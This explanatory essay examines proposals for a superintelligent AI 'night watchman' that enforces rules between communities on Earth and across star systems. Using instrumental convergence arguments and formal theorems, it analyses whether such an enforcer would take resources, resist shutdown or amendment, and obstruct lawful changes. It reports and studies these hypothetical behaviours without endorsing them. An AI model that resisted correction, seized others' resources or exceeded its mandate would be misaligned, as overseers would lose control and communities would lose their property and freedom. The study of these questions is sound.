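# The resource needs of a superintelligent rule-enforcer, and whether they would set it against the communities it protects

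## What is a superintelligent rule-enforcer, and what would it be given to do?

A superintelligent rule-enforcer is a hypothetical AI system, far more capable than any human or human organisation, whose only task is to uphold a short list of rules between communities. Each community governs itself and lives as it likes within those rules. The idea appeals to writers on the long-term future who expect people to keep disagreeing about how to live, and who would rather let each group follow its own values than see one set of values win. Without an enforcer, a single aggressive community could conquer the rest. The enforcer's mandate is the agreed list of what it must, may and may not do. A breach is a violation that the enforcer exists to prevent, such as one community attacking another.

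The political side of the idea is much older than the AI side. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick defended the night-watchman state, a government that protects people against violence, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts and does nothing else. He imagined that one might arise after people without a government hired protection agencies and one agency came to dominate its territory. That agency would forbid independents to enforce their own rights by methods it considers risky. It would owe them compensation for this, so it would protect them too. Even this minimal state therefore has to protect people who have not paid. Nozick thought taxing earnings was on a par with forced labour, and he did not explain much about how the state would raise its money.

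In the last part of the book, Nozick argued that people differ too much for any one society to be the best for all of them, so the nearest thing to utopia is a framework in which anyone may found a community and anyone may leave one. The communities need not be libertarian internally. One could hold all property in common, and another could impose a strict religious discipline on members who accept it. Nozick allowed for a central authority that would stop communities from invading one another and settle disputes that they could not settle peacefully. He listed as open problems how people would choose this authority and how they would make sure that it did only its job.

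People who think about advanced AI have also taken up the framework. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) reviewed writing by AI alignment researchers and the movements around them, and concluded that Nozick's "utopia of utopias" is arguably the closest they have to a consensus on what a good future would look like. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave an influential version in "Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism" (2014). In his thought experiment, settlers spread over a newly discovered chain of islands, and each like-minded group founds the society it wants. A central government with a few duties prevents wars, deals with harms that spread between islands, such as pollution, and shields each island from outside media it does not want. It also makes sure that children learn about the other islands and that adults can leave, and it collects taxes to pay for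 all this.

Alexander's list is longer than Nozick's, and the additions require a different kind of enforcement. An authority can prevent invasions by watching the borders, but to guarantee a right to leave it has to know what goes on inside each community, which takes more staff, more money and more intrusion. The same trade-off applies to the two recent proposals to give the job to a machine.

### A night watchman for Earth

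*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* is an essay by an AI alignment researcher who spent a week at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. After writing the essay, the researcher learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea, under nearly the same name, in 2022.

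The author assumes that researchers have more or less solved alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the aims its builders intend, but still expects the arrival of superintelligence to be dangerous. If many people have access to powerful AI, small groups could release engineered diseases. If only a few do, a country falling behind might start a nuclear war to keep an enemy from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) defines this as enough of an edge to defeat or dominate everyone else. "Everyone else" has to mean all rivals acting together, since a power that could beat each of them singly might still lose to an alliance. The author proposes that the leading powers build one AI to keep the peace between them, perhaps as the main part of a treaty between the United States and China that ends their AI race.

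The enforcer would have these duties:

- It prevents invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism. Single murders and small disputes stay with national governments.
- It prevents anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that might work against it.
- It prevents attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that its founders laid down at the start.
- It blocks premature claims to space. The author's comparison is a treaty of 1700 in which England gives up its claims in Canada and receives the whole Milky Way beyond Earth. The signatories could not have known what they were giving away.
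- It prevents other kinds of lock-in, meaning arrangements that nobody could later undo, such as a dictatorship that AI keeps in power.
- It prevents extortion and other underhand tactics in negotiations between states.

Only the first item is peacekeeping in the ordinary sense. One reader commented that the later ones would make the mandate unacceptable to major powers, because most negotiation uses some sort of leverage and no major power would let a machine decide which leverage is fair. The same reader doubted that any major power would give up invasion as a last resort. The author expects bargaining on such points and accepts that the result may be ugly. The mandate might need an explicit exception for Taiwan to bring China in.

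The author is optimistic about the use of force. If Russia masses troops against Poland, the enforcer tells Russia that the attack will fail, and a rational government backs down. If Russia goes ahead anyway, the enforcer destroys the weapons without injuring people. Early on, the founding powers might have to supply the forces and resources for this. If they refuse, the fallback is a much weaker enforcer that relies on diplomacy alone. The author wants surveillance to intrude as little as possible, and thinks an army is easy to spot and a bioterrorist somewhat harder, though "ultimately not that hard". Another commenter thought an AI inspector would have an advantage over human ones because it could search widely for one kind of weapon and then forget everything except its official report.

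The enforcer either stops a dangerous training run or audits the resulting system closely enough to be sure it will do nothing the enforcer would want to prevent. Countries will still want better AI, and it would be hard to persuade them to accept a permanent limit. So under the proposal, the enforcer also has a duty to improve itself, or to build stronger successors that share its aims, because a stronger enforcer can safely let others have stronger systems. Its needs therefore depend on the communities' progress, since it has to advance further as their technology advances.

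The author is "pretty agnostic" about where the enforcer's resources would come from, and suggests that it might earn them by taking part, ethically, in the world economy. An enforcer's provision is the resources it receives or may collect, together with the terms attached to them. The essay sets hardly any terms, with no cap on earnings and no rule about what the enforcer may buy.

The essay proposes that amending the mandate or retiring the enforcer should be possible but difficult, requiring a consensus of the world's major powers. The definition of "major power" would not name countries, since the United States and China may not be important in a century. For unclear cases, the essay suggests either a standing panel of humans, AIs or both, modeled on a court, or an instruction to the enforcer itself. That instruction might be to simulate what a certain panel would decide, or to work out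 a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength. The essay also sketches ways of dividing the enforcer's power, such as having an American and a Chinese enforcer oversee each other, or using separate systems to choose an action, check it against the mandate and carry it out.

The author regards the arrangement as transitional, meant to buy time for wiser people to decide what comes next, possibly a world government that countries join freely. A commenter found a problem with negotiating that next stage. What each party can get from a negotiation depends on what happens if the talks fail. Today the last resort is war, but under the enforcer it would have to be something else, which the founders would need to settle in advance.

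### A night watchman in every star system

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies the idea to space colonisation. It builds on a passing remark in a supplement to *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The remark was that every probe sent to colonise another star might have to carry an enforcer, to keep the colony from seizing what belongs to others.

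Forethought wants aggression prevented on the spot because galaxies are too far apart for punishment after the fact to work. If an aggressor conquers an inhabited galaxy, the neighbouring galaxies may not find out for millions of years, and may then prefer to look after their own defences. Forethought, citing Kevin Kohler, notes that historical empires held together with delays of up to about three months between the capital and the provinces.

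In Forethought's picture, defending a star system may be easier than conquering one. If so, most communities could live without much fear of their neighbours, but three dangers would remain. Colonies might race for unclaimed resources and waste much of what they gain on moving faster. One reckless civilisation might destroy all the others, for example by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light and leave no matter intact. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that vacuum decay is possible. And a cruel civilisation might create suffering on an enormous scale behind defences that nobody could breach.

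To guard against these dangers, each enforcer protects property rights between systems and prevents both the destruction of the universe and astronomical suffering. It lets a probe leave only if the probe carries a copy of the enforcer and obeys the rules against racing. Communities may also ask it to monitor and enforce contracts with distant partners, whose compliance they could not otherwise verify. They govern themselves in everything else.

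The enforcer has very large powers to back this short list. It holds a decisive strategic advantage within its system. To keep that advantage, it may have to watch industrial growth and make sure that any new superintelligence is either aligned with it or unable to interfere with it. The enforcer, or a delegate it trusts, can audit how the inhabitants use computing power and other resources. Forethought thinks it plausible that every large industrial facility would need monitoring.

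The enforcers would also have to be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole of the future, to be far below one. It describes billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, or at least 10⁹ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁵ systems. If each system's enforcer fails with probability *p* at some time in its existence, the expected number of failures is 10¹⁵ × *p*, so *p* has to be far smaller than one in a million billion. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software will make this possible. But identical copies would share any bug, and using different designs would raise the chance that at least one of them is flawed.

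Forethought's proposal omits or only briefly covers several terms that the first proposal spells out. It gives no rules for the use of force beyond requiring that nobody can challenge the enforcer. It also doesn't require the enforcer to improve itself. Forethought would instead consider holding back the probes until technology is close to its ceiling, so that the designers know what dangers the enforcer has to meet. An enforcer launched then would presumably have less need to keep pace with inventions. The proposal tentatively suggests taxes to fund public goods such as research or defence against aliens, but it sets nothing aside for the enforcer's own energy and hardware.

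Legitimate authorities, such as a vote of everyone, could add a prohibition to the rules. The enforcers in all systems would adopt it, at least until the expansion of the universe carries the most distant settlements beyond the reach of messages. The enforcer would resist removal, since its duties include detecting any attempt to take away its ability to monitor and enforce. But the enforcers might switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted so far apart that none can affect another. A disaster in one galaxy would then stay there, although cruelty within a galaxy would go unchecked. Forethought would probably oppose the whole scheme without strong guarantees that the enforcer would uphold the narrow code and nothing more.

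### Needs within the mandate and interests beyond it

That condition raises the question of what the enforcer would want. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental interest is an interest in something only because it helps to achieve a final goal, as a lighthouse keeper wants oil to keep the lamp burning. The enforcer's final goal could take at least two forms, and neither proposal specifies which. It could be to ensure that no breach ever happens, in which case the limits in the mandate are obstacles. Or it could be to carry out the mandate, including its limits.

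An enforcer needs some resources to do its job. It needs sensors to detect invasions, and computing power and energy to outmatch every other AI. The founders accept these needs when they accept the mandate, and can debate beforehand whether it justifies the resources. But the enforcer might also have interests beyond the mandate, which the founders don't accept by accepting the mandate. It might collect a second star's energy because a wider margin makes a breach slightly less likely, or obstruct a lawful amendment because a weaker enforcer would prevent fewer breaches. It might also have other goals. One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* thought this likely, citing experiments in which training a model on one narrow behaviour changed its behaviour broadly.

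In practice, it will be hard to tell whether an enforcer is doing its job or exceeding it. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals share instrumental interests such as survival and resources. The first proposal makes self-protection and self-improvement duties, and both proposals require lasting superiority. An enforcer that blocks an attempt to shut it down could therefore be doing either, and an observer would learn more from how it responds to a valid order to step aside.

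An enforcer's needs can cause conflict even when they fall within its mandate. A community that wants to build its own superintelligence will come into conflict with even a perfectly obedient enforcer. There are comparable historical cases among guarantors, which are states that promise by treaty to protect another state's independence or constitution, as Britain, Greece and Turkey did for Cyprus in 1960. But guarantors had populations and rivals of their own, so it is unclear how much of what they wanted came from the task of protecting and how much came from being states.

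Would an enforcer that cares only about its rules still have reasons to secure computing power, energy, territory and its own survival beyond what its mandate provides? And would those reasons, or the needs of the mandate itself, set it against the communities it protects?

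## Why would resources matter to an agent that cares only about order?

An enforcer that valued only the absence of breaches would still want energy and computing power if they helped it prevent breaches. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued more generally in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, even when their goals look harmless. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

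His usual example was a robot that cares only about chess. In a March 2008 conference talk, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he listed the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy, meaning energy that can do work. Having more of them helps with almost every goal, and a chess robot has no particular reason to care who loses them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument to a conditional: if an agent wants to play good chess, and more resources would help it play better, it should try to get them. The same applies to an agent that wants to keep the peace, as long as extra resources would help it do so.

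Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that an agent would rather have resources early than late, because it can use them for longer and can stop others from using them. Stopping others matters little to a chess robot but a lot to an enforcer, because a future aggressor would use energy and computing power that the enforcer doesn't control. He also expected an agent to divide its resources among its parts so that one more unit would do equal good in each. The resources an enforcer wanted would then depend on what it already had. If its founders gave it plenty of sensors, for example, it would next want computing power to analyse their data.

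The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue whatever would help with a wide range of goals and situations. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Few people feel an urge to file a tax return, but most file one because not filing would cause trouble for everything else they want. Critics such as Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, object that an agent may not pursue something just because it would be useful, let alone pursue it to a catastrophic degree.

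In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) explained more generally why resources are useful. Suppose each of an enforcer's plans gives some probability to peace, a minor breach and a major war. More energy or computing power makes new plans possible, and if the resource is useful for every purpose, the agent can improve on its old plans whichever outcome it prefers. An agent that maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) will then choose to have the resource, and will even run a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Free information can't hurt such an agent either, since the agent can always ignore it. But Tarsney warned that real choices are rarely like this, because most close off some possibilities while opening others.

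### An agent that cares about one small place

People often accumulate far more than they need, and much of the reason is status. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with nobody to impress would still have reason to acquire more than the computing power needed to run its own mind. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything it had a use for, including backup systems and defences. Getting more would also take very little effort. By building and launching one self-reproducing space probe, it could gradually settle a large part of the observable universe, if nobody lives there.

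Bostrom's closest case to an enforcer is an agent that cares only about what happens in one small volume of space, such as its home planet. It would still have reason to harvest resources from the rest of the universe, because it could use them to build computers that work out better uses of the resources at home, and to build ever stronger defences around the planet. Each addition might help very little, but each would also take less and less effort, so Bostrom thought the process could continue indefinitely.

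An impatient agent wouldn't necessarily stop either. If it values things less the further off they are, resources that arrive in a hundred million years are worth almost nothing to it today. But it discounts the resources needed to launch a probe at that time by the same factor, so the decision depends on whether, at launch, the probe's expected returns are worth more than the resources it uses.

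An enforcer also has a bounded place to look after, and it could use outside resources in the same two ways. Better planning probably matters more to it than stronger outer defences, because most of the threats come from the communities inside. The case is less alarming for those communities because Bostrom's agent gathers resources that nobody owns. His argument gives the enforcer a reason to expand outward, but doesn't by itself give it a reason to take from anyone inside. Even expansion would be awkward under the proposal in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. The enforcer there has to block premature claims to space, and harvesting the asteroids to do its job better would be such a claim.

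Bostrom also suggested that a dominant agent that isn't sure it will stay stable may avoid developing technologies that rebels could use against it. An enforcer might likewise be wary of large stockpiles, since a community that captured one would become much more dangerous.

In a footnote, he considered an agent whose only goal, to make 32 paperclips, looks as limited as a goal can be. After making them, the agent can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it uses extra resources to check. Then it checks again, in case the first check went wrong. If the first check leaves a one-in-a-million chance of an error and the second leaves one in a billion, the second check gains the agent almost nothing. But the agent cares about nothing else, so it would gain even less by stopping. It therefore keeps checking, and keeps acquiring resources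 to do so, as long as this has no downside that matters to it.

The enforcer's goal is less limited than making thirty-two paperclips, because the work of preventing every breach never ends. An enforcer that was 99.99% sure that a community had no hidden biological weapons could always inspect it once more. Each inspection would take some of the community's energy and privacy. Whether the enforcer stops depends on how much it cares about the community's loss compared with a slightly safer peace.

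### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model that makes this comparison exact. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The model's universe consists of *n* separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and it can always do nothing there.

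The agent also has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions. Its possible actions in a region depend on the resources it has allocated there, and those actions may use up resources or produce new ones. A resource can be energy or matter. In the model, it can also be a technology that the agent must have before it can take certain actions. Similarly, the agent can't affect some regions until it has obtained and used the resources needed to reach them by space travel.

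The agent gives each region's final state a value, and adds these values up:

*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ

The agent then picks the feasible plan with the highest total value. It is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally. It acts in such a region only to get resources for use elsewhere.

A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that returns whatever resources it uses and at some point yields new ones. For example, building solar panels uses energy at first and later returns it. A cheap lunch that needs no resources at the start is called a "free lunch".

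The paper's first theorem shows only that the agent loses nothing by drawing resources from a region it is indifferent to, if a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best plans. At least one best plan then includes drawing those resources, but the agent might equally well choose a best plan that leaves the region alone.

Theorem 2 rules that choice out when the resources are useful. Let *u* be the most the agent can achieve in all the other regions without drawing anything from this one. If a cheap lunch here would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere worth *v*, and *v* is greater than *u*, then every best plan draws on the region. This is because a plan that doesn't gets at most *u* elsewhere, and what happens to the region itself makes no difference to the agent.

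Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δ be the difference in value between the region's best state and its worst. If

*v* > *u* + Δ

then every best plan still draws on the region. To see why, call the value of the best state *M* and that of the worst state *m*, so that Δ = *M* − *m*. Without drawing on the region, the agent gets at most *u* + *M*. If it draws on the region and ruins it completely, it still gets at least *v* + *m*. The second total is higher whenever *v* − *u* is greater than *M* − *m*, which is the condition in the theorem. *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, an informal guide to the proofs, calls this condition a "defection threshold".

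So an agent takes resources from a region unless it cares about that region's state at least as much as it values having the resources elsewhere. Even an agent that cares that much may still take them, because the proof assumes the worst possible damage. If the agent could take the resources with less damage, it might do so for a smaller gain.

The theorems are also weaker than Benson-Tilsen and Soares's claim, in the paper's introduction, that intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources. Theorems 2 and 3 establish only that the agent takes some, and a single productive action in the region would satisfy both theorems.

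### The Bit Universe

The Bit Universe is an example of a world in which an agent takes nearly everything. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a cell that contains a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but it gives different regions different weights.

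If the agent gives a region no weight, and there are enough 0s elsewhere for it to work on, every best plan burns all of that region's cells or all but one. If the agent gives the region some weight, it still leaves at most one 0 there, and every other cell ends up as a 1 or burnt.

This example has two regions with four cells each. People live in region A, which starts as 1 0 1 0. Nobody lives in region B, which starts as 0 0 0 0, and the agent gives each 1 in B a weight of 1. The table shows a best plan for different weights on A.

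| Weight of each 1 in A | A at the end | B at the end | Agent's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | X X X X | 1 1 1 1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | X X X X | 1 1 1 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 1 X 1 X | 1 1 1 X | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 X X X | 9 |

Without energy from A, the agent would have to burn two of B's cells to turn the other two into 1s, so *u* is 2. With A's energy it can turn all four into 1s, so *v* is 4. At a weight of 0.25, the difference between the best and worst states of A is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Since 4 is greater than 2 + 1, Theorem 3 applies and the agent has to draw on A. In fact, it burns the whole region. At a weight of 0.75 the difference is 3, and since 4 is less than 2 + 3, the theorem no longer applies. The agent still burns two of A's cells, because the 0s in them were worth nothing to it.

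At a weight of 2, resources flow into A. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objected that designers choose the weights and could give the human region a large one, which would stop the agent from stripping it. But if the inhabitants liked their region as 1 0 1 0, they don't get what they want in any of the four rows. The agent cares about the number of 1s and improves the region by that standard. An enforcer that cared a great deal about order inside a community might likewise give it more order than anyone there had asked for. A larger weight would protect a community only if the designers made the enforcer care about what the community itself values.

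### One community's spare energy

Suppose an enforcer has a 99.0% chance of keeping the peace with its current resources. One community has more energy than it uses. With the surplus, the enforcer could run more sensors and analyse more of what they detect, which would raise its chance of success to 99.2%.

If the enforcer values peace at 1 and a breach at 0, the extra energy raises the expected value from 0.990 to 0.992, a gain of 0.002. The enforcer therefore takes the energy if it counts the community's loss as less than 0.002. If it doesn't care about the loss, any gain is enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumed that the agent knows exactly what each action will lead to. This example uses probabilities instead, but the comparison is the same.

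How well a threshold of 0.002 protects a community depends on how much peace is worth. Suppose the enforcer guards 100 communities and cares about each of them equally, and a breach would make them all lose everything they have. Peace is then worth 100 communities, and 0.002 of that is a fifth of a community. The enforcer would take the energy unless the owner would lose more than a fifth of everything it has. With 1,000 communities, the gain is worth two communities, so the enforcer would take the energy even if this ruined the owner.

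An enforcer could care sincerely about every community and still sacrifice the interests of one to make everyone slightly safer. The more communities it protects, the larger the sacrifice it will impose on one of them for the same small improvement in everyone's safety. Forethought's proposal covers at least 10¹⁵ star systems. At that scale, an enforcer that valued all systems equally would give up an entire system to reduce the chance of a universe-wide disaster by one in a million billion.

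The calculation has to include how people react. If the community resists, or if others see what happened and start to arm themselves, seizing the energy may reduce the enforcer's safety more than having it helps. If the seizure made a war 0.3 percentage points more likely, for example, the chance of peace would end up at 98.9%, and even an enforcer that cared nothing for the community would not take its energy.

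The enforcer might also buy the energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found that agents in their model trade and cooperate as long as this gets them more than force would. They thought that people could rely on this only while the machine was not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage, which an enforcer is supposed to have, could get more by taking what it wanted. Finding more energy elsewhere wouldn't necessarily stop it, since it could take both. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that the enforcer might earn its resources ethically in the world economy. For that to happen, the enforcer's goal has to include acting ethically, because its bargaining position won't force it to pay.

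One way to include it is to make the enforcer's own conduct part of what it cares about. If an unauthorised seizure counts as a breach, then taking the energy makes a breach certain, and an improvement of 0.2 percentage points can't make up for that. Such an enforcer's final goal is to carry out its mandate, including the limits. But the limits would prevent only what their wording covers. A rule against seizing energy wouldn't stop the enforcer from buying up the whole supply, or from asking for a gift that nobody felt safe refusing.

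### What the model takes for granted

The agent in the model compares all feasible plans and picks the best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that this comes close to assuming that the agent knows everything. A real system would use shortcuts and approximations. The researchers argued that a powerful enough system of this kind would probably strip the same regions if it could work out how, but their model can't show when it would start. The theorems also don't cover an agent that stops looking for improvements once its results are good enough.

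The agent also cares only about the final state, so it considers two plans that end in the same state equally good, even if one involves a war along the way. That is an odd way to value peace. One can fix this by including a record of past breaches in the final state, and the theorems would still hold.

The division into regions is harder to fix. The model assumes that the agent can act on each region independently, that the regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, and that the total value is the sum of the regions' values. Real physics has no such boundaries, as the paper acknowledges. An enforcer faces a further problem because peace is a relation between communities, so whether A and B are at war can't be split into one fact about A and another about B. Taking energy from A may also change what B does, which the model leaves out. The theorems fit best where taking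 a resource affects nobody's security, as with sunlight falling on an empty desert, and much less well where the energy belongs to a community with neighbours.

There are no other agents of comparable power in the model either. It can include other agents only as part of an environment whose behaviour the agent can already predict. This may be roughly right for a mature enforcer facing a single community, but it poorly describes an enforcer in its early years, or one facing the strongest coalition that could unite against it. Bostrom had a similar reservation about his own argument. He noted that an agent that starts late may find that its competitors have already taken everything, and he thought that strategic considerations between powerful agents might qualify his conclusions in ways nobody yet understood. The model also places the agent outside its environment, which makes it awkward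 to study whether the agent would protect itself from being switched off.

For these reasons Tarsney thought that such theorems could give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations. A commenter on *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* made the related complaint that nobody can prove instrumental convergence as a mathematical fact. Researchers can only build toy models in which it happens, then ask how much the result depends on the details and whether it carries over to reality. The commenter still expected it to appear in many toy models and to matter in the real world.

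The argument about an enforcer depends on a weaker claim than the full thesis, because it concerns one known goal in a fairly specific situation. If the enforcer is a maximiser, if more resources would make peace even slightly more likely, and if it gives too little weight to what their owners lose, it has a reason to take them. The strength of that reason depends on how much another unit of energy would improve safety. The 0.2 percentage points in the example are invented, and the real figure could be far smaller if an enforcer can do its job with modest resources.

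## How much computing power, energy and territory would keeping order take?

An enforcer has to watch the communities, judge what it sees, deter attacks, step in when deterrence fails and keep up with new technology. The resources this takes depend mainly on what the communities could do if they attacked one another or the enforcer.

Surveillance requires sensors, communication links and computers to interpret the recordings. Bostrom (2019) imagined an extreme version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a paper about technologies that could let a few people destroy civilisation. Everybody wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, which he gave the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". It streams to a computer network, where AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone.

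A superintelligent enforcer could do without the officers, but it would still need electricity. If each person's tag and the computers supporting it drew 10 watts, monitoring 8.2 billion people would take 82 gigawatts, a little over 2% of the electricity the world generates. At 100 watts each, it would take more than 20%. The power needed would depend mostly on how closely the AI examined each recording, and nobody knows how much scrutiny would be right.

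Judging whether a rule has been broken also takes computing power, and the enforcer often has to inspect the inside of whatever it is judging. Forethought gives the example of a computer that is supposed to be running copies of a particular person. From space, it would probably look the same as a computer running hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. An enforcer that has to prevent astronomical suffering has the same difficulty, because it can't work out what a computer is computing from its heat and power consumption alone.

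Judging people takes more resources when the enforcer makes mistakes. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. In today's world that would be over 8,000 people. If the enforcer wrongly suspected one person in 10,000 each day while looking for them, it would have to check about 820,000 innocent people daily. Using more computing power to improve its analysis could greatly reduce these intrusive checks. Bostrom expected the public to support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if such attacks had already ruined a few great cities.

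Deterrence takes more hardware than energy, because its forces stand idle most of the time. The communities also need to know roughly how strong those forces are. Stepping in uses energy in bursts and requires bases or vehicles close enough to arrive in time. The enforcer would have to rely on stepping in against the people Bostrom worried about, because they wouldn't care about getting caught.

Keeping up with new technology takes research, which needs its own computers, laboratories and test sites. It may also take more territory. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, an online essay, considers defensive AIs controlled by police forces, armies or governments, which might have no mandate to settle space even if a successful defence depended on it. An enforcer with a mandate limited to Earth could have the same problem if one of its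 communities began to build industry among the asteroids.

### Why the enforcer has to be nearby

The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* says that before mounted couriers, authority moved at the speed of the human body. Today a signal can reach any point on Earth in a fraction of a second. The enforcer's main computers could therefore be almost anywhere, and only its sensors and forces would have to be near the communities. These might not need much land. A few dozen bases and a right of passage could be enough, though the communities would probably care a great deal about where the bases were.

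An enforcer that polices more than one star system would also need to do its thinking locally in each. The nearest star to the Sun is just over four light years away, so an enforcer based here would learn of an attack there more than four years late. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 42 years to arrive. Even a laser beam fired as soon as the news came would arrive more than eight years after the attack began.

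At great distances, the enforcer would also face an attacker's difficulty in hitting targets that change course. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has drawn on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge to describe a possible war between neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, with both sides at the limits of technology. A laser would arrive without warning, but the information used to aim it would by then be five million years out of date. It could destroy planets and other things on predictable paths, but would almost certainly miss a habitat that kept changing course.

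Although a projectile can steer towards its target, the defender only has to push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it did. At 90% of the speed of light, the projectile also arrives about a quarter of a million years after the light from its launch, which gives the defender warning.

An invasion fleet is worse off because it has to slow down. Machinery at home can accelerate the ships, but nothing at the other end can stop them, so they have to carry their own braking fuel, as Millidge explains in a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). If braking takes nine tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives, the attacker has to accelerate ten tonnes to deliver one. The exhaust also makes the fleet detectable for thousands of years.

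A distant enforcer would face the same obstacles if it tried to punish a community that had prepared for it. An enforcer that travels with the first settlers is in place before anyone can build defences against it. Wiblin says an attacker would ideally do something similar, by establishing self-replicating machines in the enemy's galaxy, where they can act without long delays. This advantage is a strong argument for Forethought's plan to put an enforcer on every probe, but it also explains why a community might see the enforcer as an occupying force that arrived early.

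Local enforcers need more force in total because they can't share reserves. Suppose that putting down a rebellion in any one of ten star systems takes 60 units of force. If rebellions came one at a time and the enforcer could move quickly, 60 units would be enough for all ten. But help would arrive decades late, so each system needs its own 60 units, for a total of 600.

### Force, and what surveillance can replace

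The enforcer needs enough force to prevail over the strongest coalition that could plausibly unite against it. Suppose the communities together have 100 units of force-producing capacity. This includes the factories, energy and computing power that they could use for weapons, whether or not they have built any. The strongest coalition has 40 of these units. If the enforcer has to outmatch the coalition by 1.5 to 1, it needs

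1.5 × 40 = 60 units.

The new total is 160 units, and the enforcer has 37.5% of it. To outmatch all the communities together by the same margin, it would need 150 units, or 60% of a total of 250.

The enforcer needs much less force if it keeps the communities from turning their capacity into weapons. If surveillance holds the coalition to 2 units of usable weapons, the enforcer needs only 3 units of force, which is 2.9% of the new total of 103. The communities still have their 100 units of capacity, but they use nearly all of it for other things.

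The faster the enforcer notices and stops a secret build-up, the lower surveillance can keep the figure. Suppose the coalition can turn one unit of capacity into weapons each week.

| Time until the enforcer stops the build-up | Coalition's weapons by then | Force the enforcer needs | Enforcer's share of the new total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | 2 | 3 | 2.9% |
| 10 weeks | 10 | 15 | 13.0% |
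| 20 weeks | 20 | 30 | 23.1% |
| 40 weeks | 40 | 60 | 37.5% |

The table leaves out the resources needed for surveillance. But even if surveillance took 10 units, an enforcer that could stop a build-up in two weeks would need 13 units in total, compared with 60 without surveillance.

Bostrom described the same choice for nuclear weapons. A global authority could have every country dismantle its weapons, then inspect as intrusively as necessary to ensure nobody rebuilt them. Or it could keep its own arsenal in case somebody did. Most real arrangements would probably combine the two, because a small force is safe only as long as the sensors work. An enforcer with 3 units of force that believed the coalition had 2 would be outmatched if the coalition had hidden another 3.

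### The price in privacy

China has over 600 million surveillance cameras, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), or more than two for every five inhabitants. The article warns that AI could combine cameras, digital tracking and databases to detect violations of any rule and fine people on the spot, and it expects this to have a chilling effect on personal freedom, democracy and social progress. Bostrom similarly worried that people who think everything they do is on record may become guarded and conventional, and that those with unpopular beliefs could no longer hide in anonymity. This would be a heavy loss for communities that joined the arrangement to live differently from everyone else, even if the enforcer never punished anyone for doing so.

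The smaller the workshop needed to prepare a breach, the further the enforcer has to look into people's lives. If an attack requires a shipyard, the enforcer can watch shipyards and leave homes alone. Even monitoring all large industry, as Forethought has in mind, would not have to include homes. In Bostrom's hardest case, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries, so any kitchen could be used to build one. The night watchman for Earth would also have to find bioterrorists' laboratories, which could be much smaller than a shipyard.

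Some rules need closer watching than others. Forethought would tolerate surveillance that lets a few people avoid their taxes, but wants nearly perfect surveillance against anyone trying to trigger vacuum decay. Bostrom made a similar distinction, noting that greenhouse gases build up slowly, so a government can catch polluters afterwards, and it does little harm if a few get away.

He also suggested building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it on standby. This would protect privacy in quiet times, although he admitted that merely having the system could make oppression more likely. An enforcer that did this would also need a larger force, because any weeks that pass before it switches the system on count towards the delay in the table.

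### What it might cost in money

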